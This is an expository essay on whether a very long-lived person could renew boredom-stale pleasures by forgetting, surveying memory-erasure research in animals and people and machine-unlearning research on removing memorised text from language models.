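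Suppose she has discovered everything in chess that someone of her character could enjoy discovering. If she forgets only the occasions on which she made these discoveries, she still knows everything she discovered, so she has nothing left to enjoy discovering. If she forgets *k* of the things themselves, she can enjoy *k* discoveries again, but until she makes them she is missing *k* things she used to know.

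The forgetting proposal faces a dilemma. Deleting only her memories of events may leave an activity stale, but deleting enough to let her discover it again removes some of the knowledge and skill she is supposed to keep under premise 2. The dilemma gets worse the more her boredom comes from what she knows.

One reply is that many pleasures depend little on discovery. Few people swim in the sea to find out what it is like, and a close game can be exciting even if neither player learns anything from it. H.M. said he began solving the crosswords in his local newspaper at about 15, and Skotko and colleagues (2004) describe his love of them as lifelong.

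Gorman accepts that we need not worry about running out of pleasures such as good meals and kissing one's spouse, but doubts that they could give anyone a reason to want to live for billions of years. On this view, a person gets bored when she can't find anything interesting and worthwhile to do, and that boredom can spoil the simple pleasures too. This may be true of our chess player, but it seems less likely to be true of everyone. The reply is also a better defence of long life than of forgetting. If a pleasure never depended on discovery, a person can usually go back to it after a rest with her memories intact.

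The same is true of Bruckner's point in *Against the Tedium of Immortality* that satisfied desires often return with time. A long break would help the woman who has seen the film five times. After a hundred viewings and a century's break, she might well want to see it again, but if she still knows every shot, her interest may not last to the end.

Partial forgetting is a better reply, because *k* does not have to be large. A reader who remembers the murderer but has forgotten the clues can enjoy working out how the detective caught him. The chess player could forget much of her opening theory but keep her ability to recognize patterns, so she would have plenty to rediscover without becoming a beginner. If knowledge and skills fade with disuse, she could arrange this by doing other things for long enough.

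For example, a woman with ten great interests might spend thirty years on each in turn. She would come back to chess after 270 years away, probably rusty enough to enjoy relearning much of it. But she would be at her best in only one or two of her interests at a time. Elina Makropulos would have to stop singing for more than two centuries to enjoy relearning it, and she might reasonably refuse. Defenders of the proposal would also have to weaken premise 2 to say that a person keeps most of her knowledge and skill at any one time and can recover the rest.

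For some pursuits, even partial forgetting would be a mistake. Gorman suggests that a painter might never tire of trying to paint her best picture yet, since each success gives her something new to beat. She does not need to forget anything to keep going. If she forgot her earlier pictures and what she learned from them, she might spend years painting one of them again and believe it was her best.

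## Removing particular memories from a living brain

The patients described so far lost their memories wholesale, without anyone choosing which. To remove the memory of one event, somebody would have to find it in the person's brain and delete it without harming the memories and knowledge around it. Neuroscientists can do something like this in mice, for one simple kind of memory and with a lot of preparation. They have managed far less in people, and several early successes have not held up.

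A memory can seem to be gone for three reasons. The brain may have lost its record of the event, or it may have kept the record but lost the emotion attached to it. Or the record may be intact but inaccessible, as W.J.'s memories of college were until they came back. Permanently losing access to the memory would be enough to make an evening at the theatre feel new again. But if our playgoer lost only the emotion, they would still remember every performance and might find the next one duller than ever.

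### How groups of cells hold a memory

The German biologist Richard Semon introduced the word *engram* in 1904 for the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. Karl Lashley later searched for engrams by removing pieces of cortex from rats that had learned mazes, but no single piece turned out to be essential. According to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*, researchers largely gave up looking for engrams after this failure. Lashley's student Donald Hebb later helped revive the search. He proposed that an event activates a group of cells and strengthens the connections among them, so that activity in part of the group can later set off the rest.

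Researchers can now find such groups because active neurons switch on certain genes. They use these genes to label the cells that were active while a mouse learned something, and can later turn those cells on or off. Turning them on can make the mouse behave as if it remembered, and turning them off makes its recall worse.

In most of these experiments, a mouse or rat learns to fear a place where it received a foot shock. In others, it learns to fear a tone that came with the shock. The animal shows its fear by freezing. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2013), in *CREB and neuronal selection for memory trace*, report that about 70 per cent of neurons in the lateral amygdala, a region needed for such fears, probably receive the relevant signals, but only about a quarter change with learning. Neurons with more of a protein called CREB fire more easily. When researchers added CREB to some neurons in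 normal mice, those neurons were about three times as likely as their neighbours to become part of the memory trace.

A trace also extends well beyond one region. *Mapping memory at scale* (Sierra, Ortega-Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which activating labelled cells in several regions together produced stronger recall than activating those in any one region. The cells involved also change over time. In one experiment, hippocampal cells labelled during training had fallen silent by the twelfth day, while cells in the prefrontal cortex had become able to support the memory. Deleting an old memory might therefore require targeting different cells from the ones that first stored it.

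### How recall can make a memory changeable

Researchers long believed that a memory was fragile only for the first minutes or hours after it formed. National Geographic's *Shocking Memories Away* (2013) describes an early experiment that challenged this view. In 1968 the psychologist Donald Lewis and his colleagues trained rats to fear a sound, played it again a day later, and immediately gave the rats an electroconvulsive shock to the head. The rats lost their fear of the sound. Another group failed to repeat the result the following year, and the idea never reached the textbooks.

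Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux revived it in 2000. Their main experiment, as *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes it, had four steps:

1. Rats learned to fear a tone that came with a shock.
2. A day later, the researchers put them in an unfamiliar box and played the tone without a shock, so that they recalled the fear.
3. Straight afterwards, the researchers infused the rats' amygdalas with either anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, or an inactive fluid.
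4. The next day, they played the tone again and measured how much the rats froze.

The rats given anisomycin after recall froze less, while rats given it without first hearing the tone stayed afraid. The drug also worked on a fear that was two weeks old, but had no effect if the researchers waited six hours after recall to give it. Nader and his colleagues concluded that recall makes a stored memory unstable for a while, and that the brain has to make new proteins to store it again. Researchers call this second storage *reconsolidation*.

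If they are right, a doctor would not need to know which cells held a memory. The patient would think of it, and a drug that reached the whole region would weaken only that memory.

But the experiment measured only freezing, which cannot show whether the record itself was gone. *Rescue of long-term memory after reconsolidation blockade* describes an experiment in which animals learned to fear a place. Anisomycin in the hippocampus after recall reduced their freezing, as expected, but one more shock, given as a reminder, brought the old fear back. The animals could also learn to fear a new place, so the drug had not permanently damaged the hippocampus. To check that the reminder shock had not taught a new fear, the researchers gave anisomycin after it as well. The fear still returned, so some record of the first fear must have survived.

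*Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* notes that such drugs, at doses high enough to cause amnesia in animals, would be severely toxic to humans.

### Killing the cells that hold a fear

A memory is less likely to come back if the cells that held it are dead. Jin-Hee Han's team in Sheena Josselyn's laboratory tested this in mice in *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009). The team used a virus to give a small share of neurons in the lateral amygdala extra CREB and make them vulnerable to diphtheria toxin. Three days later, the mice learned to fear a tone. Neurons with extra CREB tend to join the memory trace, so the vulnerable neurons were now likely to hold the memory. The researchers tested the mice, injected the toxin, and tested them again 2, 5 and 12 days later.

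The mice froze little at all three later tests. Killing a similar share of neurons without extra CREB did not reduce freezing, unsurprisingly, since the toxin destroyed fewer than 15 per cent of the neurons in the region. Kim and colleagues, whose group includes Han, describe several checks for wider damage. Mice that lost the neurons before training learned the fear normally, and mice that had lost the memory could learn it again. The most important check for selective removal showed that the procedure spared another memory, a fear that mice had learned before receiving the virus.

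*The first two decades of CREB-memory research* contrasts this result with an experiment in which Yu Zhou and colleagues only temporarily quietened the CREB-rich neurons. Those mice remembered the tone poorly during the treatment but normally without it, so the treatment had blocked access to the memory without erasing the record. Han's mice probably lost the record of the learned fear, or an essential part of it.

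However, Han's team had arranged where the memory would go before the mice formed it. Nobody can do that for a play someone saw thirty years ago. Fear of a tone is also very different from memory of an evening. A person with the same loss might stop flinching at the tone but still remember the training session, and a test of freezing could not reveal that memory.

More recent methods are gentler. In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025) made a single gene, *Arc*, more or less active in labelled hippocampal cells in mice. *Arc* helps connections between neurons change. Mice with less active *Arc* froze less where they had been shocked, and mice with more active *Arc* froze more. Both effects occurred even when editing began four days after training, when the memory should have been stable. The edited mice moved roughly as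 much as other mice and seemed no more anxious. The researchers could cancel the strengthening with a second protein but did not report cancelling the weakening. The weakened memory may have been recoverable, so it is safer to say its expression was reduced than that it was erased.

A single memory may have separable parts. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026), researchers separately labelled four groups of hippocampal cells that were active before a shock, during it, while the mouse froze, and while it did not freeze. Silencing the cells from the shock or from freezing reduced later recall, but silencing the other two groups did not. Somebody might therefore be able to remove the worst part of a memory and leave other parts.

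Rat experiments from the same year show that a single early test can be misleading about whether a memory will last. In *A Critical Time Window of Neocortex Modulation for Remote Fear Memory*, researchers infused anisomycin into part of the prefrontal cortex after rats had learned to fear a place. Rats that received it half an hour after training remembered poorly on day 2 but normally on day 14, while rats that received it 18 hours after training showed the opposite pattern.

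Almost all of this research concerns unpleasant memories, as *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* points out. Our playgoer wants to forget evenings she enjoyed, and we don't know how well the same methods would work on pleasant memories.

### Attempts in people

Many human experiments use propranolol, a common beta-blocker that people can take safely. *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation* describes early successes in which people took the drug before or after recalling a fear they had learned in the laboratory, and later startled less at the thing they had feared. The drug reduced their emotional response but left their factual memory intact. Someone who wants to forget a play would need to lose the factual memory instead.

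Even that effect is unreliable. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same laboratory later failed to reproduce one of its own results. Some researchers instead ask people to recall a fear and then expose them repeatedly to the feared thing without harm. *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, reports that this can reduce fear for at least a year if recall comes ten minutes before the exposure, but not if it comes six hours before. But the fear may still be there at first. In one of three experiments in *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* (2025), which involved 75 people, the early reduction in fear disappeared when magnetic stimulation interfered with the prefrontal cortex. This suggests that people were initially holding the fear in check.

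In a study published in 2014, Marijn Kroes and his colleagues tried to remove the memory of something more like an event. They worked with about forty people receiving electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) for severe depression. In ECT, doctors pass a brief current through an anaesthetised patient's brain to cause a seizure. The participants watched two narrated slide shows, each telling a disturbing story in eleven pictures. In one, a car hits a boy and surgeons reattach his feet. A week later, the researchers showed them part of the first slide of one story and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, asked questions to make them recall it. Some had ECT immediately afterwards and took a multiple-choice test on both stories the next day.

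National Geographic reports that these patients answered 25 per cent of the questions correctly about the story they had just recalled, the score expected from guessing among four options. They scored 35 per cent on the other story. Patients who had no ECT scored about 50 per cent on the recalled story and 40 per cent on the other.

These scores need a correction for guessing. If people guess whenever they do not know, someone who knows a share *k* of the answers will score *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. By this formula, the ECT patients knew none of the answers about the recalled story and 13 per cent of those about the other story, while the untreated patients knew 33 and 20 per cent. ECT after recall had a large effect, but patients could barely remember the spared story even without ECT, so the experiment is a weak test of whether the rest of a person's memories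 would be safe.

Gizmodo's *Electroconvulsive therapy can erase unwanted memories* reports that a third group, tested about 90 minutes after ECT, still remembered the recalled story. Because the seizure had not erased the story immediately, this fits the idea that their brains were failing to store it again. But a test the next day cannot show whether the story would have returned later. It is also uncertain whether the seizure caused the forgetting. *Propofol Modulates Early Memory Consolidation in Humans* cites a similar experiment in which sedation with the anaesthetic propofol, without ECT, had almost as strong an effect. In *Propofol Modulates Fear Memory Reconsolidation by Inhibiting D2 Receptor-Expressing Neurons* (2026), propofol given after recall also reduced fear in mice, with no detectable harm to their working memory or movement and no change in anxiety.

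Attempts with people's real memories have had smaller effects. Wiedemann, Trumm and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of electroconvulsive therapy on reconsolidation of autobiographical memories*, compared 19 patients who had answered questions about their lives the day before their first ECT session with 19 similar patients who had done so at least two days before. On a 71-point interview, the first group lost an average of 1.4 points over the course of treatment, while the second gained 2.4. Recall shortly before ECT may have done some harm, but the patients were not randomly assigned to the groups, and a loss of one or two points is much less than losing the memory of an event.

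In *Effectiveness of Emotional Memory Reactivation vs Control Memory Reactivation Before Electroconvulsive Therapy* (2020), Scheepens, van Waarde and colleagues read patients vivid accounts of painful events from their own lives about ten minutes before each session. Of these 32 patients, 25 per cent recovered from their depression, compared with 29 per cent of the 34 who heard about sleep and exercise instead. The researchers measured depression but not recall, so the memories might have weakened without relieving the depression. They also suggest that old memories may resist this treatment, or that they gave it too long after recall.

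Milder methods have given mixed results. Schwabe and Wolf (2009), in *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, asked people to recall events from their past and then learn a story. A week later, they remembered the neutral events less well, but their memory of the emotional ones was unaffected. Van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, could not replicate a related experiment that used pictures, with 96 participants. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, found that new information altered an old memory only when people were in the same mood at every session. This suggests that some apparent changes to a memory depend on the state people are in when they try to retrieve it.

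Even the original method of 1968, electroconvulsive shock after recall, remains in doubt. Elahi, Hong and Ploski (2020) report in *Electroconvulsive Shock Does Not Impair the Reconsolidation of Cued and Contextual Pavlovian Threat Memory* that it did not weaken the fears they tested. ECT would also be unsuitable for anyone who only wanted to forget *Hamlet* in order to enjoy it again, because patients commonly lose personal memories from before the treatment, and for some the loss lasts many months (Martin, Gálvez and Loo, 2015, *Predicting Retrograde Autobiographical Memory Changes Following Electroconvulsive Therapy*).

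### Cells that belong to many memories

Nader told National Geographic that, the day after his paper came out, several women emailed LeDoux to ask whether he could erase their memories of their ex-husbands. Those memories would be harder to target than the memory of a tone, because an ex-husband appears in thousands of events.

The brain seems to use some of the same cells to represent a person in every memory that includes them. Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can use these electrodes to record single neurons. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe *concept cells*, which respond to one person or thing in whatever form it appears. Some respond to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and to her written and spoken name. One of these cells also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her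 in *Friends*, but not to the rest of the cast. When researchers paired a picture that activated a neuron with one that did not, the neuron could begin responding to both within hours.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga think the hippocampus stores an event largely as links between such cells, which point to details held elsewhere in the brain. If so, the cells for our playgoer's friend take part in every memory of him. Killing them, as Han killed neurons in the amygdala, might weaken all those memories when the aim was to remove only one evening. It might also damage what she knows about him, because we can't clearly tell from the cells' responses whether they reflect knowledge or memory. For example, one neuron responded both to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, the star of the film *Airplane!*, which could reflect either knowing that he was in the film or remembering watching it. This is *entanglement*,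 in which the same components serve both a particular memory and more general knowledge or abilities. It also occurs in artificial neural networks.

A more careful procedure would leave the cells alone and cut the links between them. As a simplified example, suppose that one evening linked five things: the friend, the theatre, *Hamlet*, an actor who forgot his lines, and a thunderstorm on the way home. That makes ten links, one for each pair. The three links among the friend, the theatre and *Hamlet* probably belong to other evenings too, so cutting all ten would damage those memories. Cutting only the seven that involve the actor or the storm would leave her knowing that she and her friend used to see *Hamlet* there. The forgetting proposal lets her keep such knowledge, called personal semantics, so an incomplete deletion might suit her quite well.

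Some researchers believe that the hippocampus also has neurons for individual events, which would make a better target. They asked people to imagine unique episodes and recall them later, and found neurons that were active both times. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the experiment compared only one trial of each kind and did not test two memories involving the same person. A larger set of trials that included such memories showed no sign of these neurons. But birds that hide food have sparse patterns of hippocampal activity that identify individual occasions, so the idea is not far-fetched.

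### Letting the details fade

Ordinary forgetting does not require anyone to find the cells that store a memory, and it tends to remove details before the gist. In an example from Arruda and Quian Quiroga, a child hears at school that Paris is the capital of France. Years later she remembers the fact but has forgotten the classroom and the teacher's voice. Sierra and colleagues describe something similar in mice, whose hippocampal circuits rewire over time so that a memory formed in one place also guides their behavior in places that only resemble it.

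Letting a memory fade is safer for our playgoer's knowledge than deleting it early, but it is less useful for renewal, because the gist that remains includes the play's plot. If she deleted her memory of the evening soon after first seeing a play, she might also lose the ending and could be surprised by it again. If she let the memory fade, she might forget the storm and the actor's mistake but still know who dies.

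Deleting memories through recall would also be slow for someone who has seen *Hamlet* hundreds of times. She would have to recall each evening separately, and most will have merged into a general impression. The evenings she could still pick out would mostly be those that moved her, and in Schwabe and Wolf's experiment the emotional memories were the ones that did not weaken.

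## Why particular memories are hard to remove from a trained neural network

Engineers find it hard to remove one memory from an artificial neural network without affecting anything else, even though they can read and change every number in the network and restore a saved copy if a change does harm. Neuroscientists cannot see most of the connections that hold a memory in a brain. If brains store memories in a similar way to networks, better access would not be enough to delete one memory without affecting the rest. Research on networks cannot establish whether brains do store memories this way, but it lets researchers measure how much removing a memory damages whatever else is stored in the same connections.

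Most of this research concerns language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and sometimes memorise passages word for word. A memorised passage is the nearest counterpart of an episodic memory, but the model need not store when it was trained on the passage or what came before. Similarly, a person may be able to recite "To be, or not to be" after forgetting how she learned it, and her memory of the speech is then semantic. Removing a passage from a model therefore tests whether a particular item can be removed from a store of general knowledge, but does not directly test whether memories of events can be removed while facts stay.

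### How training writes every text into the same weights

A language model is a long calculation. It takes in some text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The weights are the adjustable numbers in this calculation, and a model may have billions of them. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them by repeating four steps:

1. The model takes in the beginning of a passage and assigns probabilities to the next token.
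2. The training program computes the *loss*, which is high if the model gave the true next token a low probability.
3. For each weight, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next passage.

This procedure is *gradient descent*. If *w* is a weight, *L* the loss and *a* a small step size, then

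new *w* = *w* − *a* × (the slope of *L* with respect to *w*)

The rule by which our playgoer came to expect her friend to be late is a special case of this, with a single weight *p*. All forty dinners affected *p*, and nobody could pick out the twelfth dinner's effect by looking at *p* alone. Someone with a record of all the dinners could work out what *p* would have been without the twelfth by redoing the calculation with the other 39.

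A language model can be retrained from scratch without the unwanted text. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe this solution as trivial in principle but far too expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. A cheaper method divides the training data among many smaller models and combines their answers, so that only the models trained on the unwanted item need retraining. This has worked for image classification, but Lizzo and Heck think it is rarely practical for modern language models because it requires a special training process and much more storage.

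Researchers therefore look for shortcuts that change a trained model directly, so that it loses chosen information and keeps the rest. They call this *unlearning*.

### Two answers in one matrix

A very small case shows why a shortcut can do damage. Much of a network's calculation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights, or matrices. We can think of a matrix *W* as a memory that takes in a cue, or key, and returns an answer. Suppose it returns *v*₁ for the key *k*₁ and *v*₂ for the key *k*₂:

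*W k*₁ = *v*₁ and *W k*₂ = *v*₂

Let the key *k*₁ be the cue for the evening when an actor forgot his lines in *Hamlet*, and the key *k*₂ the cue for the play's plot. Both keys have length 1. Because both cues involve the play, the keys overlap by 0.6, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical.

The obvious way to erase the evening is to subtract *v*₁*k*₁ᵀ, a matrix that returns exactly *v*₁ when given *k*₁, but this also corrupts the plot. The first answer becomes *v*₁ − *v*₁ = 0, as intended. But because *k*₂ overlaps with *k*₁, the matrix returns 0.6*v*₁ when given *k*₂, so the second answer becomes *v*₂ − 0.6*v*₁.

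A better edit ignores whatever the two keys share. Let

*u* = (*k*₁ − 0.6*k*₂) / 0.64

The overlap of *u* with *k*₁ is (1 − 0.36)/0.64 = 1, and its overlap with *k*₂ is (0.6 − 0.6)/0.64 = 0. Subtracting *v*₁*u*ᵀ therefore erases the first answer completely and leaves the second unchanged.

This correction makes the edit 1.25 times as large, because *u* is 1.25 times as long as *k*₁. If the keys overlapped by 0.99, the edit would have to be about seven times as large. A larger edit can do more harm to other answers. For example, let each key be a pair of numbers, with *k*₁ = (1, 0) and *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that *u* = (1, −0.75). A third key, *k*₃ = (0, 1), has no overlap with *k*₁, so the crude edit would not have changed its answer, but the corrected edit adds 0.75*v*₁ to it.

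No edit can erase the matrix's answer to *k*₁ while leaving its answers to *k*₂ and *k*₃ unchanged. Because *k*₂ and *k*₃ span the whole plane, every other key is a combination of them, including *k*₁ = (*k*₂ − 0.8*k*₃)/0.6. A matrix maps a combination of keys to the same combination of answers, so if its answers to *k*₂ and *k*₃ do not change, its answer to *k*₁ cannot change either. The same limit applies to longer keys. If each key is a list of 1,024 numbers, a perfect edit becomes impossible once the keys whose answers must stay the same include 1,024 that are linearly independent, and a language model has to handle far more contexts than that.

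Real networks have many layers of matrices with other operations between them, which gives more ways to remove one memory without disturbing others. An edit that slightly disturbs thousands of answers may also do no noticeable harm. The example explains why removing a memory can damage others, but not how much damage to expect in practice.

Lizzo and Heck have used the same kind of correction on language models. Their method finds the directions in the weights that a task depends on, sets aside the part shared with similar tasks, and removes only the rest. They report that it removes the chosen task well and preserves similar tasks better than simple subtraction does. However, it removes whole tasks, and a single passage may affect the weights much less than a task does.

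### Stories and random strings

How badly memories are entangled seems to depend on what the model has memorised. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model with about 344 million weights on short, simple stories. It saw 20,000 of them once and another 100 of them 128 times each, and it memorised the repeated ones. For comparison, they attached random strings of tokens to 100 stories and repeated those 128 times instead. They then tried two existing methods for finding the neurons most responsible for a memorised text and switching them off. (A neuron here is a small unit of calculation inside a layer.)

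Both methods damaged the model's general ability more when the target was a story than when it was a random string. One of them removed the strings very effectively but had trouble removing the stories at all. We should expect this if memorising a story builds on general knowledge of English. That knowledge doesn't help with a random string, but it lets the model guess many of the next words in a story, so the model only has to learn the rest.

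*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how models change during training, describes an earlier experiment by Jing Huang and colleagues that supports this explanation. They investigated which internal components cause a model to produce memorised text, and found that more than half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens relied only on components for general language modelling. Removing those components would also damage the model's other uses of language.

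Even memories of random strings may share parts of a network. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes small language models that memorised random sequences of ones and zeros. The layers that process each position in a text on its own held associations specific to one sequence, but the attention heads, which carry information between positions, learned patterns that made further sequences easier to memorise. Deleting a sequence's own associations might be fairly safe, but deleting everything that helps to retrieve it would also affect the other sequences.

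The degree of entanglement varies, and some networks keep memorised items in a smaller area. In models that generate images from text, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traces signs of memorisation to a small number of attention heads in the early layers. Those heads contained 61 per cent of the neurons that an older method had linked to memorised images, and 77 per cent of those in the first four layers. But knowing where a memory is does not guarantee that it can be removed safely, because the same heads may do other work.

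### Why training tends to mix memories with abilities

Ghosal and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why ordinary training entangles memories with general abilities. They consider a simplified two-layer network trained on many examples that it sees once and one that it sees repeatedly. The network could memorise the repeated example by using a feature that belongs to that example alone, in which case the memory could later be erased without affecting anything else, or by slightly adjusting the features it uses for everything. They prove that, under their assumptions, gradient descent does not end with the first, cleanly separated solution.

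The proof relies on the known fact that, when training starts from suitable values, gradient descent in such networks finds the perfectly fitting solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Spreading a change over many weights keeps this sum small. Suppose memorising the example requires changing the output by 1. If a single special feature supplies the whole change, one weight changes by 1, which adds 1 to the sum of squares. If ten equally active features each supply a tenth, they add only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

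The theorem does not show that all memories are entangled. It covers a network much simpler than a language model, and it assumes, among other things, that the network's general solution uses small weights to begin with. It also rules out only complete separation, so a memory that was nearly separate might be easy enough to remove. The experiment with the stories is better evidence about language models, and the theorem suggests that the experiment's result was not peculiar to those stories or that model.

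### Reserving neurons before training

If ordinary training mixes memories with abilities, engineers could try to keep them apart from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first tested a simple way to do this, similar to one Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. They divided the neurons in each layer into two groups. Repeated stories could change only the weights of the memorisation neurons, and all other text only those of the general neurons. After training, they switched off the memorisation neurons.

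This failed in two ways. Even before they switched anything off, the model was worse at predicting new stories, because its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated ones. Switching off the memorisation neurons then made it worse still, and the damage grew with longer training. The general neurons had learned to work alongside the memorisation neurons, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. Suppose the right output for a sentence is 10 and the memorisation neurons contribute 3. The general neurons will learn to supply the other 7, so the output will be 7 when the memorisation neurons are switched off.

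Their own method is looser. In the first experiments, 70 per cent of the neurons in the relevant layers were shared and learned from every text. The other 30 per cent formed a pool of "memorization sinks". Each text had an identification number that determined which 30 per cent of the pool was active while the model learned from it, so a repeated story always activated the same neurons. Different stories could activate some of the same pool neurons, because there were far more texts than neurons in the pool. After training, the researchers removed the whole pool.

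The method relies on training text reinforcing general lessons more often than memorised details. Nearly every text reinforces the rules of English, so the shared neurons learn them well. Between repetitions of a particular story, other texts partly overwrite its exact wording in the shared neurons but disturb its sink neurons much less often, so the wording gradually collects in the sink neurons. Because the active part of the pool changes from text to text, the shared neurons cannot come to depend on any particular part of it.

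With the pool removed, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories, which it had predicted almost perfectly before, rose to about 66 per cent of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so a good deal of the memory was gone, but not all.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens, mostly ordinary text with some stories mixed in. With standard training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on stories the model had never seen. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap. After the removal, models of both sizes still predicted new stories about as well as models given standard training on the repeated stories, and at least as well as models that had seen each story only once.

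This comes closer to the forgetting proposal than most unlearning does. The models kept general lessons from the repeated stories but lost much of the stories' wording, just as our playgoer is supposed to keep what forty dinners taught her about her friend and forget the dinners. But half the gap remained, which is a lot, and Ghosal and colleagues did not test whether a determined person could recover the stories.

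The method also has to be in place before the model learns anything. The training program must identify each repetition of a text to activate the right neurons. Mistakes in up to 10 per cent of the labels did little harm, but the separation was much less effective when half were wrong. Han's team likewise had to arrange which neurons would hold a mouse's fear before the mouse learned it. Neither technique could remove a memory that had already formed in the ordinary way.

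### Removing the least shared parts of the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited trained models, aiming to find the parts of the weights that few texts rely on and remove them all at once. To do this, they used *curvature*, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction. Curvature is high if a small move makes the model's predictions much worse and low if it makes little difference.

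The edit has three steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At the chosen matrices, record the signals that go in and how the loss depends on what comes out.
2. Use these records to split each matrix into components, and rank them by their estimated curvature, averaged over all the text.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a set share of the total (60 per cent in the main experiment), and set the rest to zero.

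Memories can be found among the components with low curvature because curvature is averaged over many texts. For any one memorised passage, some direction in the weights matters a great deal, and a slight change along it disrupts the model's recitation. But different passages depend on different directions. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one passage in ten thousand and zero for the others has an average of only 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage has an average of 1, a hundred times as high. Averaging therefore ranks directions that many texts share above those that matter only to single texts.

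The main experiment used a language model with 7 billion weights, small by the standards of 2026. Merullo and colleagues collected passages that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. The edit reduced exact recitation of such passages from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. It also reduced exact recitation of memorised historical quotations, which were not used to tune the method, from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. A rival method, which needs examples of what to forget, did nearly as well on the passages, but the model could still recite 60 per cent of the quotations exactly.

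The effect on the model's other abilities varied widely. The table gives scores after the edit as a share of the original model's scores.

| What the model had to do | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answer questions with the source text supplied ("open book") | 93–99% |
| Answer factual questions from its weights alone ("closed book") | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
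| Recite memorised text exactly | 3–16% |

The losses in arithmetic could be very specific. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model followed the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added these up to 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the model had memorised its sums or calculated them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Either would explain why arithmetic depended on components with low curvature.

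Common facts survived better than rare ones. The model remained nearly as good as before at naming a country's largest city, but its score for naming the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent. The playgoer might likewise forget the walnut allergy that her friend mentioned only once. Unlike the model, though, which had learned its rare facts, she might never have learned about the allergy as general knowledge.

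These results are mixed for the forgetting proposal. A model can lose most of its word-for-word memory and still reason well. But the proposal is also meant to preserve factual knowledge, and this edit lowered the model's score on closed-book questions by between a seventh and a quarter. It also made the model about 20 per cent worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. And the edit is closer to a full wipe than to selective removal, because it reduces recitation in general and cannot target a single passage.

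Removing memories can even improve a network if what it memorised was arbitrary. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of an image classifier's training pictures, so the network could learn those labels only by memorising them. After the edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5 per cent of those pictures, down from 81.6 per cent, and the correct label for 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5 per cent. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. It had evidently learned enough about the true categories to classify many of the mislabelled pictures correctly once the memorised labels were removed. Like the random strings, the false labels had little to do with anything else the network had learned.

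Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their edit removes memories completely, and they expect some to resurface if the model is trained further.

### Whether the information has gone

A model that no longer recites a passage may have lost it, or may still hold it in a form that does not reach the output. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to August 2026, call the second outcome *behavioral suppression*. The strictest standard for removal is that nobody could distinguish the model from one trained without the text. A model that only refuses to answer falls well short of that. Similarly, W.J., the student whose memories of college came back, still had those memories stored while unable to recall them.

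Suppressing a memory would be enough for renewal if the suppression lasted, but in language models it often does not. The information can come back when a question is rephrased, when the model is trained a little further, or when its weights are stored less precisely. Someone who lives for centuries will keep learning and will meet many reminders of what she has forgotten.

Since at least 2024, researchers have looked inside altered models to check whether information was deleted or only suppressed. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested twelve methods on image classifiers that were supposed to forget a category, such as birds. They identified the internal features that stood for birds in the original network and restored them in the middle layers of the altered one. With several methods, the altered network recognised no birds before the restoration and nearly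 all of them afterwards. One method that reset whole layers showed no recovery. Even retraining without birds left them recoverable. The retraining had started from a network already trained on a huge collection of images, and Jang and colleagues think the network kept its bird features from that earlier training.

Their test has a weakness, because the restored features come from the original network. A recovery may show only that the later layers of the changed network can still use information about birds when given it. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) give good reason for this concern in *TULIP*, where they taught one language model facts about invented authors and kept a second model that never saw those facts. The second model predicted 61 per cent of the tokens in the answers correctly, presumably because many were easy to guess. When they copied a single internal state from the first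 model into the second at the right layer, the second model predicted every token correctly. It had nothing to recover, so producing an answer from a borrowed state cannot prove that a network had stored it. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that researchers who use attacks to extract forgotten text should also test those attacks on strings the model never learned.

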